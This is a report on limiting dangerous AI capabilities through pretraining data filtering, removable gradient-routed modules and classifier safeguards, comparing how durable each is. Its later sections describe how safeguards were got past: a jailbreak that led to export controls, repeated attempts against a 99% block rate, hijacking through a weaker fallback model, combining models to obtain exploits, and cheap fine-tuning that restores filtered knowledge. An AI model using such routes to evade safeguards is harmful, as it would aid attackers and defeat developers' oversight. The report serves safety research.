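Data filtering goes further than leaving out training tasks, which Anthropic did with Opus 5, because it removes dangerous text from the pretraining data. A model can't reveal what it never learned, however cleverly a user words a request, and someone who downloads the model can't simply switch the protection off. They can train the model further, though, and researchers disagree about how much of the protection would remain.

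### How a filter works

Filtering has five steps:

1. Developers label a sample of documents as dangerous or harmless, and use it to train a classifier that gives every other document a score.
2. They choose a threshold for the score.
3. They remove everything above the threshold, or mask it, which means the model reads the text but does not learn to predict it.
4. They train one model from scratch on the filtered data and, for comparison, another on all the data.
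5. They test both models on the forget set (the abilities they want gone) and the retain set (the abilities they want to keep).

The threshold for flagging a document matters most for the balance between safety and usefulness. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are dangerous, and recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter flags. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 documents are dangerous.

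| Threshold | Documents flagged | Dangerous ones among them | Precision | Recall | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% | 20 |
| Middle | 200 | 90 | 45% | 90% | 110 |
| Low | 1,000 | 99 | 10% | 99% | 901 |

Most of the harmless documents that the filter removes will be on subjects close to the dangerous one. Suppose 1,500 of all the harmless documents are about ordinary biology, and every harmless document removed is one of these. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one then catches nine more dangerous documents, but raises the share of ordinary biology documents removed from 7% to 60%.

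Researchers often summarise a classifier by its F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The score is 0.67 for the high threshold, 0.60 for the middle one and 0.18 for the low one. The high threshold scores best even though it leaves 40 dangerous documents in the data, because F1 weights a missed dangerous document and a lost harmless one equally. A developer worried about weapons might reasonably prefer the middle threshold.

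In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their best classifier, a large model with an F1 score of 0.96, was too expensive to run on all the data, so they used a small one that scored 0.94. When they combined the two, the filter stopped working, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than an unfiltered one. They had measured F1 on documents written by a language model, which may not have resembled real ones.

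Accuracy on weapons-related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% with the small classifier alone. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly at this threshold, while stricter filtering mainly lowered scores in chemistry and biology. The drop in weapons-related accuracy was modest, partly because the unfiltered model scored little better than guessing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

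### A two-stage filter for biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering against an opponent who has the model's weights. The filter first searched each document for terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. This stage took very little computation and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two of the terms. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents then examined the rest. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

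They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a short final stage with more specialised text. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 4.96% of documents there.

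The researchers measured the effect of filtering with the biology questions in WMDP, on which the unfiltered model scored just over 50%. But always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model could do nearly as well with no knowledge of biology. They therefore made two stricter tests. One left out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, and the other had the model judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

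On the first test, the filtered models scored below the unfiltered model but above chance. On the second, they scored at about chance. They showed no apparent overall decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, which included ordinary high-school and college biology. So filtering widened the gap between the models' level in ordinary biology and their level in threat-related biology, at least as far as multiple-choice questions can measure it.

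O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. At first, circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia text, so a customer could undo it by accident. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

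The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the post-training methods withstood. The researchers also added false documents about biological threats to the training data to make the knowledge harder to restore, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

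### When the prompt supplies the missing information

Filtering keeps dangerous knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use such knowledge when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but easy with the summary of a particular scientific paper. Filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented them from using it this way, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both further training and information supplied in the prompt.

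A model that can search the web could make up for some of what the filter removed from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone with access to such a model could search the web too, so the model would add little. This is convincing for single facts, like those in their test, but less so for a capable agent that can find fifty papers, notice that two of them disagree and work out which is right. Their models were too small to show how much such an agent would help.

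### Filtering words instead of documents

Dangerous information may take up only a few sentences of an otherwise harmless document. A filter for whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the harmless text with them. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too weak to show dangerous abilities. Of the subjects they wanted the models to retain, biology was the most closely related to medicine. They counted diagnosis, treatment and virology as medicine, but not public health or psychology.

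They compared two ways of treating a medical token. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch", and the filter flags "inserted the catheter". With masking, the model still reads those words when it learns to predict "before lunch", but it never learns to predict the words themselves. With removal, a blank marker replaces each flagged token, so the model never reads the flagged words. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the flagged words. Removal prevents this but breaks sentences.

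Text datasets rarely have a label for every token, so Rathi and Radford generated their own. They used a tool that breaks a larger model's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, and picked out about 600 medical features. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one. Labelling all the data this way would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier, which reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text.

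Their results show why whole documents are a poor unit for filtering. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. Their classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore discarded a lot of non-medical text and left medical text in the documents it kept.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. At the largest size, token removal caused a 7,000-fold slowdown and document filtering a 30-fold one, and the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores but had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

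The loss was clearer in free-form answers, where the models trained with token filtering answered common health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One filtered model attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media. An answer like that doesn't help anyone seeking medical knowledge, but it could mislead someone who doesn't realise that medical content was filtered out of the model's training.

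Filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training. When the researchers flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold to remove more text and training a larger model, which learned the useful subjects from what remained. But stricter filtering still reduced performance on everything to some extent.

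### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Ideally, a filtered model should refuse dangerous questions instead of inventing nonsense. One objection to filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones.

The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The researchers think that a model trained with token removal can distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, and that this is enough for it to learn when to refuse.

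This would also explain why models trained with token filtering were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, such as neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would find it hard to make it answer questions about headaches while refusing those about viruses.

### Protein models that have never seen a virus

Developers already filter the training data for specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Both released the weights. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify open release.

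Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK institute and several universities, tested that justification in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a text model learns to predict words. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, based on the design of ESM-2, a widely used model. They made four filtered datasets. The narrowest filter removed proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

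The filters made models worse at filling in viral proteins while barely affecting other proteins, and the effect was greater in larger models. The researchers also tested how well models ranked mutations by their laboratory-measured effect on a protein. From the smallest model size to the largest, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral mutations (95% interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much on other mutations. Filtering therefore changed how fast the two abilities grew with model size, as well as the gap between them at a given size.

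However, the effect was uneven across virus families. At the largest model size, retroviruses accounted for about three-quarters of the decline in the ability to fill in proteins, and they were the only family with a statistically clear decline in the ability to rank mutations. Broader filters also had diminishing returns, since removing 42 times as many proteins increased the effect only about 1.6 times in models with 650 million parameters.

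Further training on the removed families restored nearly all the lost performance, though performance on other proteins fell slightly. The computing time cost at most about $80, even for the largest model. Further training on permitted measurements of non-viral proteins, without any of the removed data, closed 63% of the original gap in ranking viral mutations. An unfiltered model given the same training also improved and stayed ahead.

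### Why removal seems to last longer in some experiments

The protein study and *Deep Ignorance* seem to conflict mainly because they judge durability by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared the *Deep Ignorance* filter with weaker safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues compared the protein filter with an attacker's budget. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens takes about 13 billion billion operations. Recovery in the largest protein model took 14 to 24 billion billion. The protein filter therefore took at least as much computation to undo as the *Deep Ignorance* filter, even though it sounds more fragile. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable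 data.

Results also depend on how researchers define recovery. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of up to about 1 billion parameters. It measured how much further training a filtered model needed to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one.

| What the filter removed | Model size (parameters) | Further training for recovery | Share of pretraining |
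|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on biological threats | 6.9 billion | Up to 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Viral proteins | 3 billion | Under 1.4 billion tokens | Under 0.5% |
| Medical documents | 1 billion | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Medical words | 1 billion | 0.23 million tokens | 0.001% |

The first and third rows both describe document filtering, yet the amounts differ about 3,000-fold. Much of this difference probably comes from the tests. Brief training on medical articles teaches a model their style and common phrases, which quickly improves its predictions. Answering biology questions requires facts, which a model learns more slowly. The medical models were also smaller and were trained on far less text, so the unfiltered ones had learned less medicine and were easier to match.

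Glarou and Jaggi also tried a more active method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step to predict some of the removed medical documents worse. Recovery at the largest size then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone, though they note that this is still very little in absolute terms. The method also makes classifier errors more damaging, because the model may be trained to do badly on harmless documents that the filter flagged by mistake.

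Access to the removed data may matter more than computing time. Most of the relevant protein sequences are in the public domain, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably left out the cost of finding them. Suitable text about biological threats is harder to obtain. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training text could cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would be hundreds of times as much as the computing. Genuinely dangerous text may cost more still, because few people have the expertise to write it.

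Limiting access to data could therefore make filtering last longer, but restricting data on one dangerous species would do little if data on its near relatives remained public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that DNA models can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases, for example by generalising between species of the same genus. In the protein models, by contrast, removing one viral family had little effect on others, which suggests that the models learned little about one family from another.

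Larger models may also cost more to restore. The protein model with 3 billion parameters is 20 times the size of the one with 150 million, and restoring it cost roughly 30 to 80 times as much. If that trend continued, a model 100 times larger than the largest one tested would cost between $10,000 and $70,000 to restore, though this is a long extrapolation from a few models, each trained only once. That much would deter most hobbyists but not a government or a well-funded group. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* similarly concludes that filtering biological models slows or deters attackers but does not block them outright.

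It is less clear whether filtering text becomes more durable with scale. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less further training, as a share of pretraining, to undo the filtering, while the protein study found that they needed more. This is partly because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes any fixed amount of further training a smaller share. But in the *DETER* experiments, the absolute amount needed after document filtering also fell slightly, from 0.13 million to 0.10 million tokens, as models grew about ninefold. As models grow, filtering can therefore become more effective at first without becoming harder to undo.

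### Skills that do not come from particular documents

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on specific facts that appear in few documents. Bengio and colleagues note that it seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, and O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge from propensities. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. A model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts, and it may need to see abuse in training to learn to avoid it. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect that filtering would make a model more honest.

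Hacking is harder to filter than virology because much of the skill is ordinary programming, as Opus 5's progress in exploit writing suggests. Removing articles about exploits might eliminate particular techniques, but removing everything that teaches a model to debug code would severely damage its programming ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the overlap between attack and defence in cybersecurity as an open question for filtering. It also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter correctly classified as harmless.

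Reasoning ability could weaken filters for biology as well. Someone who knows enough chemistry can work out some facts they have never read, and a more capable model could presumably work out more. A capable model may also learn a lot from the little that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents. They warn that the trend they found could reverse in models large enough to learn dangerous skills from a few missed examples. None of these experiments used a model larger than 6.9 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far more capable.

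Labelling gets harder at that scale too. Rathi and Radford relied on labels from models much stronger than the ones they were training, and a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger one to use. It also can't easily learn by trial and error, since testing a new filter means pretraining another model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls interventions in pretraining data potentially powerful, but warns that the experiments can be expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A company might not notice that its filter wrongly removed much of the text about biology until it has paid for the training run.

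## One model with several profiles: removable modules and controlled access

Data filtering gives everyone who uses a model the same profile. A virologist developing a vaccine may need detailed answers about how a virus enters human cells, and a stranger may have no good reason to ask, but a filtered model can't answer either of them. A developer could train another model on unfiltered text for the virologist, another for a security engineer, and so on. But if access to each of four sensitive subjects can be allowed or denied, there are 2⁴, or 16, possible profiles, and pretraining 16 leading models would cost far too much.

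Developers have two cheaper options. They can store sensitive knowledge in removable parts of a single model, which researchers have tried on small models. Or they can leave the model whole and screen requests, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

### Steering knowledge into chosen parameters

In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates a gradient for each batch of text, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. Knowledge about viruses therefore ends up spread across parameters that also handle grammar and arithmetic, and nobody can remove it cleanly afterwards.

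Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which parameters each training example updates. The developer reserves some parameters for a sensitive subject and blocks part of the gradient, so that text on that subject changes mainly the reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets those parameters to zero to delete the knowledge.

A toy model with two parameters shows how gradient routing differs from ordinary training. Its output is r + f, where r holds general knowledge and f is reserved for the sensitive subject. General text has already set r to 2, f starts at 0, and the sensitive text requires an output of 4. Both parameters affect the output equally, so ordinary training raises each by 1, to r = 3 and f = 1. Deleting f then leaves an output of 3, so half of what the model learned from the sensitive text remains. With gradient routing, only f changes,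 from 0 to 2, and deleting it returns the output to 2.

*Beyond Data Filtering*, from December 2025, describes an improved version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few units in every layer of the model and treats text in three ways:

- **Text labelled as sensitive** passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved parameters.
- **Text labelled as harmless** passes through the model with the reserved parameters set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
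- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

The original version blocked gradients at the signals passing between parts of the network, which also disturbed learning in other parameters. The newer version blocks only the updates to particular parameters. In a direct comparison, it removed more of the sensitive knowledge from the model and did less damage to its other knowledge.

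### Why mislabelled text does less harm

If a data filter misses a dangerous document, the whole model learns from it. But a filter that catches nearly all such documents also discards many harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* illustrates this with the biology classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, which found 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were dangerous.

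Gradient routing tolerates missing labels better because of an effect that researchers call absorption. Training on labelled text first makes the reserved parameters good at the sensitive subject. Unlabelled text on the same subject then mostly changes those parameters too, even though its updates aren't restricted to them.

The researchers tested this by training a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the sensitive subject and hid a varying share of the Spanish stories among the unlabelled text. With filtering, the model's Spanish improved quickly when even a few Spanish stories remained in the training data, but it improved more slowly with masking. Measurements of the gradients confirmed that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters. As model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, less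 Spanish leaked into the rest of the model. However, the masked model's English was somewhat worse than the filtered model's.

Two languages are easy to tell apart, so the second experiment is more informative. The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using a classifier that made errors. At any given level of general knowledge, the masked model had less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the biology articles. It also had less than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment.

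Masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%, so a developer would need more computation to get an equally knowledgeable model. This would add roughly $6 million to the cost of a $100 million training run.

### How GRAM builds several profiles into one model

Selective gradient masking, as tested, produces a model that can be used with or without its knowledge of one subject. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, extends the idea to several subjects that a developer can switch on and off separately.

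Each layer of a standard language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the signal for each token. GRAM keeps this block as the core and adds a smaller module beside it for every sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in),

where h_in is the incoming signal, E₁ is the core, E₂ to E_N are the modules, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core's switch, m₁, is always 1.

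Suppose the modules are for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language, in that order. The stranger gets the switches (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so each block's output comes from the core alone. The virologist gets (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which adds the output of the virology module. Each profile is only a list of switches, so one copy of the model can provide all 16.

During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts are active and which parts learn. These were the settings in the main experiment on real subjects:

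| Text in the batch | How often | Active parts | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 80% of general batches | Core | Core |
| General | 20% of general batches | Core and one random module | Both |
| Virology | 50% of virology batches | Core and virology module | Both |
| Virology | 50% of virology batches | Core and virology module | Virology module only |

"Core" in the table includes everything the modules share, such as the parts of the model that relate words to one another.

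Letting sensitive text, such as virology, change the core makes the model better at everything, including what the developer wants to remove. Roland and colleagues varied this setting in a small model and measured the results as compute ratios, meaning the share of its full training that an ordinary model needed to do equally well. When sensitive text never changed the core, the ratio was 0.88 on retained subjects and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the gap between retained and removed subjects hardly changed.

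Turning on random modules in some general batches keeps the modules from interfering with performance on general text. Without this step, the small model's ratio on general text was 0.98 with every module off but only 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. A virologist using the virology module would then have had a worse assistant for everything except virology. But if a module is active in every general batch, the core comes to depend on it and performs badly without it.

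### A test on children's stories

Roland and colleagues first trained models with 26 million parameters on about 2 million synthetic children's stories. They chose four of the 48 topics to be removable, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline. They compared GRAM with models trained separately on filtered data and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible.

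| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM almost matched the filtered models in every column and needed one training run instead of five. Neither method removed much, though, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires ordinary English, which the model learned from the other 44 topics.

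The separation also held when the researchers increased the number of removable topics from four to 20. Removed topics became slightly easier to predict, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The next experiment used models with 800 million parameters and real text. The general data were 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and research papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each had only about 40 million tokens. The general data included papers in the same format as the sensitive ones, so that a module could not look useful just by learning how papers are laid out.

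On general, retained and removed subjects, GRAM again did about as well as filtering. So did a simpler method, in which Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only and then added a small adapter for each subject. These results give little reason to prefer GRAM for a company whose users each need one sensitive subject.

GRAM's advantage appeared when several subjects were active together. With all four modules on, it was as good at virology as with the virology module alone. The adapters, when combined, interfered with one another and made the model worse at everything. GRAM never trained with all its modules on, and the researchers don't yet know why it combines subjects better.

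GRAM also did better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data for models with 400 million parameters. The ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

This is good evidence for absorption, but the labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss documents that are unusual or that mention a dangerous subject only in passing. Such documents may be too different from the labelled examples for a module to absorb.

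### Larger models and limited attacks

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three subjects. As models grew, the removed subjects' compute ratio fell, while performance on general text and virology stayed close to the ordinary model's. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, except for an unexpectedly high virology result at the largest size, which the researchers attribute to the training settings.

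They suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which carry over to any subject. A larger model has already learned those, so more of its further progress on nuclear physics comes from text about nuclear physics, and removing that text reduces that progress more. If so, modules should be able to create a wider gap in today's leading models than in these experiments. But the largest models tested are far smaller than the leading ones, and each result at 2 billion parameters or more comes from a single training run.

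Removed subjects were also harder to restore in larger models, partly because of the test's design. The simulated attacker always had about 0.5 million tokens of text on each removed subject, which was about a fifth of the text on that subject in the smallest model's training data but only 0.2% in the largest model's. The researchers chose this amount to represent a limited attacker, and they expect that more data would partly restore the removed knowledge even in a filtered model. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used up to about 600 times as much text.

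Unlearning after training takes less compute than any of these methods because it starts from a finished model, but its effects are easier to undo. In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring knowledge of biology took 13 million tokens of further training after an unlearning method called RMU, compared with 92 million after selective gradient masking and 85 to 92 million after filtering. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Unlearning usually trains a model not to produce certain answers but leaves intact the internal pathways through which new training can change those answers. Two models can therefore give identical answers on release and differ greatly in how fast they learn the forbidden subject. Their method is designed to close these pathways before release, and it resisted further training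 better than the unlearning methods they compared it with.

### Fable and Mythos: one model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's commercial system varies the safeguards on one model and removes nothing from the model itself. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Mythos is the same model with some of them lifted. Anthropic did the same with versions 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November.

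When a classifier flags a request to Fable, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic considers this a much better experience than a refusal. The classifiers also flag attempts at distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

The September system card from Anthropic describes how Fable 5.1 screens for cyberattacks. A small detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags those that seem related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. Most conversations never reach this second stage, which takes more compute.

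The fallback gives Fable the newest model's abilities in most subjects and an older model's in cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was almost identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and so gave attackers nothing they could not get from Opus 4.8. The difference in access is large, because Mythos 5.1 completed about 11 times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests. This difference would shrink if Anthropic replaced the fallback with a newer model that was better at writing exploits.

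### What the safeguards cost ordinary users

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average does not show how heavily they affected some users. If 2% of sessions were about biology and all of them fell back to Opus 4.8, the overall rate could still be under 5%, but biologists could not have used the new model in their own field. The real situation was close to this, because Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back on most biology and chemistry requests.

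Anthropic said it had deliberately made the safeguards too broad so that it could release the model sooner, and it later narrowed them. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 then had 60% fewer false alarms about cybersecurity. Like Opus 5, it let everyone search for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, and it still blocked exploit writing.

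Some false alarms remained, and Anthropic blames them for the 5.1 points that Fable 5.1 lost on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks include speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Part of the loss may be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about two points. Fable 5.1 still scored higher than Opus 5, at 55.8% compared with 52.3%.

### Getting past the safeguards

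Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Within weeks of launch, another jailbreak technique prompted US export controls, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. They were available again by 1 July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

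A block rate of 99% protects well only if attackers can't keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason to look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to these models, including traffic from business customers, for 30 days for that purpose.

The fallback model can itself be a weak point if it is easier to manipulate than the main model. paddo describes tests from the Fable 5.1 system card in which attackers tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent. In one test, safeguards meant to stop dangerous users sent the most suspicious requests, 64% of the total, to a more easily manipulated fallback model. Every successful attack came from the fallback's answers, and none came from the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself.

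Attackers can also combine models. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing group, spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and failed. It obtained four exploits, each time by also using a second, weaker model. A profile that looks safe for one model may therefore understate what a person with access to several models can do.

### Programmes for vetted users

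Mythos has several profiles because Anthropic can lift each safeguard separately. In June, Anthropic gave cyber defenders the model without its cyber safeguards. It also planned to give selected biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards still on. In GRAM's notation, these would be different switch settings.

By September there was also a Life Sciences Verification Program. According to paddo, it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government and was open only to US organisations. Anthropic also planned to add Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, and meanwhile recommended Opus 5 for security work that Fable would not do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both programmes had expanded by November, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research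 could apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic offers narrower access through Claude Security, a product that searches a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. They benefit from the stronger model's ability to find flaws but can't instruct it directly, so Anthropic has less need to vet each of them.

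### Removing an ability or restricting it

Removing a module protects better than classifiers do against someone who has the weights. Classifiers run on the developer's own computers, so they can't protect a published or stolen model. A developer that publishes a GRAM model can delete the virology module first, and anyone who wants the knowledge back has to train it in again. But a company that serves several GRAM profiles has to keep the complete model, and a thief who copied it would get every module.

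Classifiers are easier to repair than removable modules. Anthropic had a new classifier in place within weeks of the jailbreak that led to the export controls, whereas a developer that found a module had failed to capture some dangerous knowledge might have to pretrain the model again. Classifiers can also block a request that contains dangerous information, such as a pasted virology paper. A model without its virology module could still make some use of the paper.

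GRAM's training computation does not increase with the number of profiles, and its active modules add at most 10% to the size of the MLP blocks. Its main drawbacks are engineering work and risk. Roland and colleagues warn that it would complicate the training of a leading model, and nobody knows whether post-training would preserve the separation between modules. Screening needs no change to pretraining, but the developer has to run the probe on every conversation, and users bear the consequences of its mistakes.

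Classifiers can also draw finer distinctions than GRAM, which divides knowledge by subject, using labels the developer chooses before pretraining. Its virology module would contain the knowledge that vaccine researchers need and the knowledge that weapon makers need, so permission to use it would cover both. Classifiers can be applied to individual requests, so Anthropic was able to permit searches for flaws in source code while still blocking exploits. Users are also more likely to notice a classifier's errors. When a classifier wrongly flags a question about graphics chips, the user gets a notice along with a weaker answer, whereas a model with a module switched off may give a poor answer with no sign that anything is missing.

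Some dangerous abilities may not fit into a module. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the models for the task and attributes the result to their biological reasoning. Removing virology papers might therefore not remove such an ability. The same may be true of exploit writing, which builds on ordinary programming skills. GRAM's experiments measured how well models predicted cybersecurity papers, not whether the models could break into a computer.

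Either approach can enforce a decision about who qualifies as a virologist, but somebody still has to make that decision. Anthropic sets the criteria for its own programmes, though it has consulted the US government on expanding access to Mythos. Export controls removed access to both models for everyone, including legitimate users. Under the rules that paddo describes, a qualified vaccine researcher at a university outside the United States could not have joined the life sciences programme in September. GRAM would let a developer withhold virology from that researcher more securely, but it would not help the developer distinguish her from an unqualified user.

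## How evaluations, funding and rules steer what developers build

A developer may be able to withhold help with virology from strangers or train a model to forecast well, but it needs a reason to do so. Outsiders can supply reasons by publishing tests, paying for abilities they want and making rules about abilities they fear. Developers can treat a test score as a target to raise through training, or as a limit to stay below because they would lose money or customers by crossing it.

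### Tests as targets

Anyone who can score a model's answers automatically can also use those scores to train it. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a task in which a model receives the genome of an unfamiliar pathogen and has to find the ten earlier papers most relevant to making a vaccine. In an evaluation, the evaluator uses a scoring guide to score the model's list, say at 0.6, and records the result. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm uses the same score as a reward and adjusts the model so that better lists become more likely. The test cases can also serve as training tasks, so whoever builds a good test has already built most of a training environment.

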